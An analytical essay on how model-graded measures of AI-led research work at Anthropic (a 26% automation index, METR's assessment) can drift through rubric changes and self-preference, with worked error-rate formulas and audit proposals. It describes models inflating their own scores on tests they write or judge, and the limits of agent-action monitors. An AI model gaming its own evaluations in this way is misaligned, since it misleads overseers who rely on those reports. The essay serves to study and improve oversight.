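The grades come from written records, including Anthropic's Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to grade how much of the work Claude had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

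These three articles describe the scale and the sampling, but they do not give the rating prompt or name its author. They also do not report whether Anthropic kept the prompt fixed from February to August, or how many of the ratings people checked. The public therefore cannot verify these details, but their absence is no reason to think that the ratings drifted.

The wording of the rating prompt could change the index considerably because so much of the work is rated just below AL4. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, more than 64% must be at AL3. A rubric (the part of a rating prompt that defines the grades) that moved one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the index by over six points. Even a very small edit could move tasks up. For example, changing "AI completed most of the task" to "AI can complete most of the task" would make the rubric also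 count tasks that a person mostly did but that Claude could have done.

If agents log their work more fully than people do, a rater will find more evidence of Claude's contributions. The measured share will then rise as agents become more common, even where they contribute no more than before.

Claude's share of tasks can also rise because the mix of tasks changes, even if Claude takes over no work from people. Suppose people do 100 tasks in January. By August they still do the same 100, and Claude leads 35 small new ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is then 35/135, or 26%. TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison with a basket of tasks from January 2026 showed no increase in wholly new tasks done by people. This eases the opposite concern, that staff had moved on to work that an older list of tasks would miss, but it doesn't show how much of Claude's 26% is work that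 people used to do.

### How a rating prompt changes the result

The effect of a looser rubric is easy to calculate if the rater's error rates are known. The detection rate is the share of true cases that the rater recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly counts:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Suppose AI leads 30% of the work at a company, and the rater labels 90% of those tasks and 5% of the rest as AI-led. The measured share is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 30.5%, which is close to the true 30% because the missed tasks and the wrongly counted ones nearly cancel.

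A model then revises the rubric to make it clearer, and the false positive rate rises to 15%. The measured share becomes 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 37.5%. AI's share in the published series would rise by seven points, even though neither the AI systems nor the work had changed.

Someone who knows the error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

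With the new rates, the corrected estimate is (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 30%. An analyst who did not know about the revision and used the old rates would get 38.2%, which is slightly further from 30% than the uncorrected 37.5%.

The same formula limits how much of Anthropic's rise a change of rubric could explain. The February result was below 1%, so the rater wrongly assigned "leads" to at most slightly more than 1% of the tasks that didn't merit it. For a looser rubric to explain the whole rise, the rater would have had to assign the grade wrongly to 26% of tasks by August. If the false positive rate had risen to only 15%, with a detection rate of 90%, the true share in August would still be about 15%.

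The only other way the rise could appear without a change in the work is if the rater missed most of the true cases in February. If Claude had already led 15% of the work then, a rater that detected only one case in twenty would have produced a figure of 0.75%. An error that large seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require a human check of the February ratings. Most of the rise is therefore probably real, but the exact figure of 26% is much less certain.

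Very low rates are more sensitive to small errors. Anthropic also has an automated monitor that checks its agents' actions before they take effect. Mint reports that in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or 0.002%. False alarms on another 0.002% of decisions would double that rate. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. Those are the highest-priority cases, so they cannot show how often the system is wrong about ordinary ones.

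### Other work that Claude grades

Claude also graded programming sessions with Claude for Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an earlier account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The Claude judge could check the record for corrections, so the grade did not rest entirely on its opinion, but it still had to decide what counted as "clearly" doing what the user wanted.

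Another test relied more on judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview, a later model, won 64%.

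As Anthropic points out, this is not a fair contest between people and models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins, is more informative than either number, since every model faced the same moments. But the comparison assumes that the judge and its prompt stayed the same, and that the newer model's suggestions did not win partly because they were closer to the judge's own writing style.

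Some of Anthropic's measurements avoid these problems. With each release, the company gives Claude the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance, and the new code must pass the same correctness checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result is a running time, so it does not depend on a judge's prompt, but the test covers only one well-defined part of research.

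Past events can also be used to partly check an AI's assessments. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes to its software and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This detection rate is trustworthy because the bugs had already caused trouble. Judging the reviewer also requires its false positive rate, which the account does not give, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

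### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

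Sources describe Anthropic's role in METR's assessment differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it a report commissioned by Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that Anthropic invited METR to review its data, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company had started the process and that METR was free to reach its own conclusions. So Anthropic asked for the assessment and supplied the data, but apparently did not pay for it.

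METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other evidence and doubts, METR estimated that the speed-up was about 2 times, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

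METR's result cannot confirm or refute the 26%, because METR measured how fast the models improve and the R&D Automation Index measures who does the work. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and staff told METR that this kind of help currently matters most. It could be lower if the tasks Claude leads have little effect on the next model.

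METR's figure is useful mainly because it does not depend on Claude's grades. If someone loosened the rating prompt, the R&D Automation Index would rise but the growth in test scores would not change. A large jump in the index without faster growth in test scores would therefore be a reason to check the prompt, though it would not prove that the prompt caused the jump.

Salvaggio objects that the measure's tests contain problems whose answers software can check, and that companies now train models on this kind of problem. Better scores might therefore be weak evidence of ability in harder parts of research, such as choosing a question. METR accepts part of this objection and warned that its measure could exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. It also thought the measure could understate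 future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

The choice of data affects the result too. Infobae notes that Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, but he accepted that it made METR's work harder to check. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

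### Tests written by models

For several years, researchers have used models to write tests. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic described the approach in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One model wrote questions about a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and another filtered them. This produced 154 sets of questions, and human workers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The method was fast and cheap, and the researchers used it to find behaviours that nobody had tested for on that scale.

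Those tests mostly measured how a model behaves. A test of capability also needs correct answers, which makes the writer's mistakes more serious. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and an answer key, and 10 answers in the key are wrong. When the model takes the test, it repeats those 10 mistakes and gets 75 of the other 90 questions right. A second model also gets 75 of the 90 right, and answers the 10 questions with faulty keys correctly.

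| | Score by the model-written key | Score by a correct key |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the test | 85 | 75 |
| Rival | 75 | 85 |

The faulty key reverses the order of the two models, and no one could detect this from the results without checking the key.

Experiments have found this kind of favouritism. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models scored too high on tests they had generated, because of the subjects they chose, the style of their questions and errors in the answer key. Combining questions from several models reduced the effect. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (Wenda Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model gained an advantage on translation tests when it either wrote the test material or judged the answers, and a larger advantage when it did both.

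If a model could also revise the prompt that generates the questions, the bias might grow. Some questions in a draft test may be ambiguous or have disputed answers. To find them, a model might answer each question again and drop those on which its answers disagree. That would remove some bad questions, but also many that the model finds hard, and it would keep any question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. After several rounds, the test would look cleaner and the model's score would be higher. Stroganov's models set mostly routine questions for their own prompts, which suggests that models do not reliably look for hard cases on their own.

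A model can still safely propose questions when software can verify the answers or people have checked the answer key. Even then, it would be wise to leave that model's own score out of any comparison.

### Reports and forecasts

A report on AI can mislead even if all its figures are correct, because the author decides which question to answer and when to stop looking for evidence. Salvaggio recounts an experiment in which agents received research questions from then-unpublished papers. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and assess the results, and the original researchers then graded them. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not use feedback and continued with approaches that were plainly failing. The graders had already worked on the same questions. A model reviewing the reports without that knowledge might have been easier to satisfy, since finished-looking code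 restored models' confidence in the programming experiments.

Public evidence on this subject is also thin. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes it as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A model that searches for evidence on AI research will therefore find many pages that draw on few sources. Mint, Business Today and TecnoAndroid all give a figure of 26% that comes from one post by Anthropic. NDTV and ETV Bharat published largely the same text about METR. If a model counts each article as separate confirmation, it will become more confident without any new evidence. If it then writes "given the strong evidence that AI is accelerating research" into its prompt, the next round will start from that claim and may never return to the original post.

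The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had a private version of the August 2026 report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A summary of the review would be reassuring if the prompt covered only present danger and worrying if it covered only the threshold, though both summaries could be accurate.

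Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. If the author keeps every version of the prompt with its forecast, the comparison can show whether the revisions helped. A report on what AI can do today may never get such a test, so readers need another way to check it.

### How to audit a model-written assessment

An audit should start by freezing the prompt before anyone sees the results and publishing it with the name and version of the model that used it. Anthropic already fixes the goal and measure of its code-speed test in this way. If a rating prompt contains confidential examples, the company could give the full text to an auditor and publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash would show that the prompt had changed, but not how. A hash would have been enough to date the disputed lines in the character file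 of the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

If the prompt has to change, the auditor should run the new version on the old data as well. Suppose AI's true share in the invented company rises from 30% in February to 40% in August, and the auditor switches to the looser rubric between those dates.

| | February's work | August's work |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 30.5% | 39.0% |
| New rubric | 37.5% | 45.0% |

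The company would publish 30.5% and then 45.0%, a rise of 14.5 points. Using either rubric for both figures gives a rise of about 8 points, so the rest comes from the change of rubric. The company also needs to rerun the old data when a new model replaces the old one as rater, even if the prompt stays the same, which requires keeping the original records.

Where a model has helped to write the rubric, the auditor should repeat the process from two opposing first drafts, which could tell the rater to choose the higher grade in doubtful cases and the lower grade, respectively. After the model has revised both drafts, the rater should use each revised version to grade the same tasks. Results of 29% and 31% would mean that the starting point hardly mattered, while 18% and 45% would mean that the published number mostly reflects the choice of first draft. As with the opposed forecasts earlier,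 agreement between the two versions would not show that the rubric is right. Nobody seems to have tried this with rating prompts, and the nearest evidence comes from chains of rewritten texts and from debates with assigned sides.

A judge from another developer can help detect self-preference. If Claude, as the judge, estimates that Claude led 26% of the tasks and two other companies' models estimate 15%, the difference needs explaining. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since different companies' models can share the same errors, as they did in the salary and programming experiments. A company will not want to send its internal messages to a competitor, so the outside judge would probably have to be a model it can download and run on its own machines.

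The most informative check is to have people rate a sample of tasks without seeing the model's grades. PromptOps used human ratings this way to detect when its judge had gone wrong. The sample must be random, because reviewing only flagged or surprising cases would not reveal the error rates. It need not be very large. In a sample of 400 tasks from the invented company, about 280 would be tasks that AI did not lead. The model would wrongly count about 14 of these as AI-led under the old rubric and about 42 under the new one, too large a difference to be chance. With 40 tasks, the counts would be one or two under the old rubric and four under the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

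People's ratings can also be unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An audit should therefore ask people to grade particular tasks from the records, using the same written definitions as the model, with at least two people grading each task. If they often disagree about whether Claude led a task, the definition is too vague to support a precise percentage from either people or the model.

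Some of the raters should come from outside Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measurements such as the R&D Automation Index. These evaluators would be well placed to grade a few hundred of the index's 15,000 tasks by hand, and could publish the error rates without revealing the tasks.
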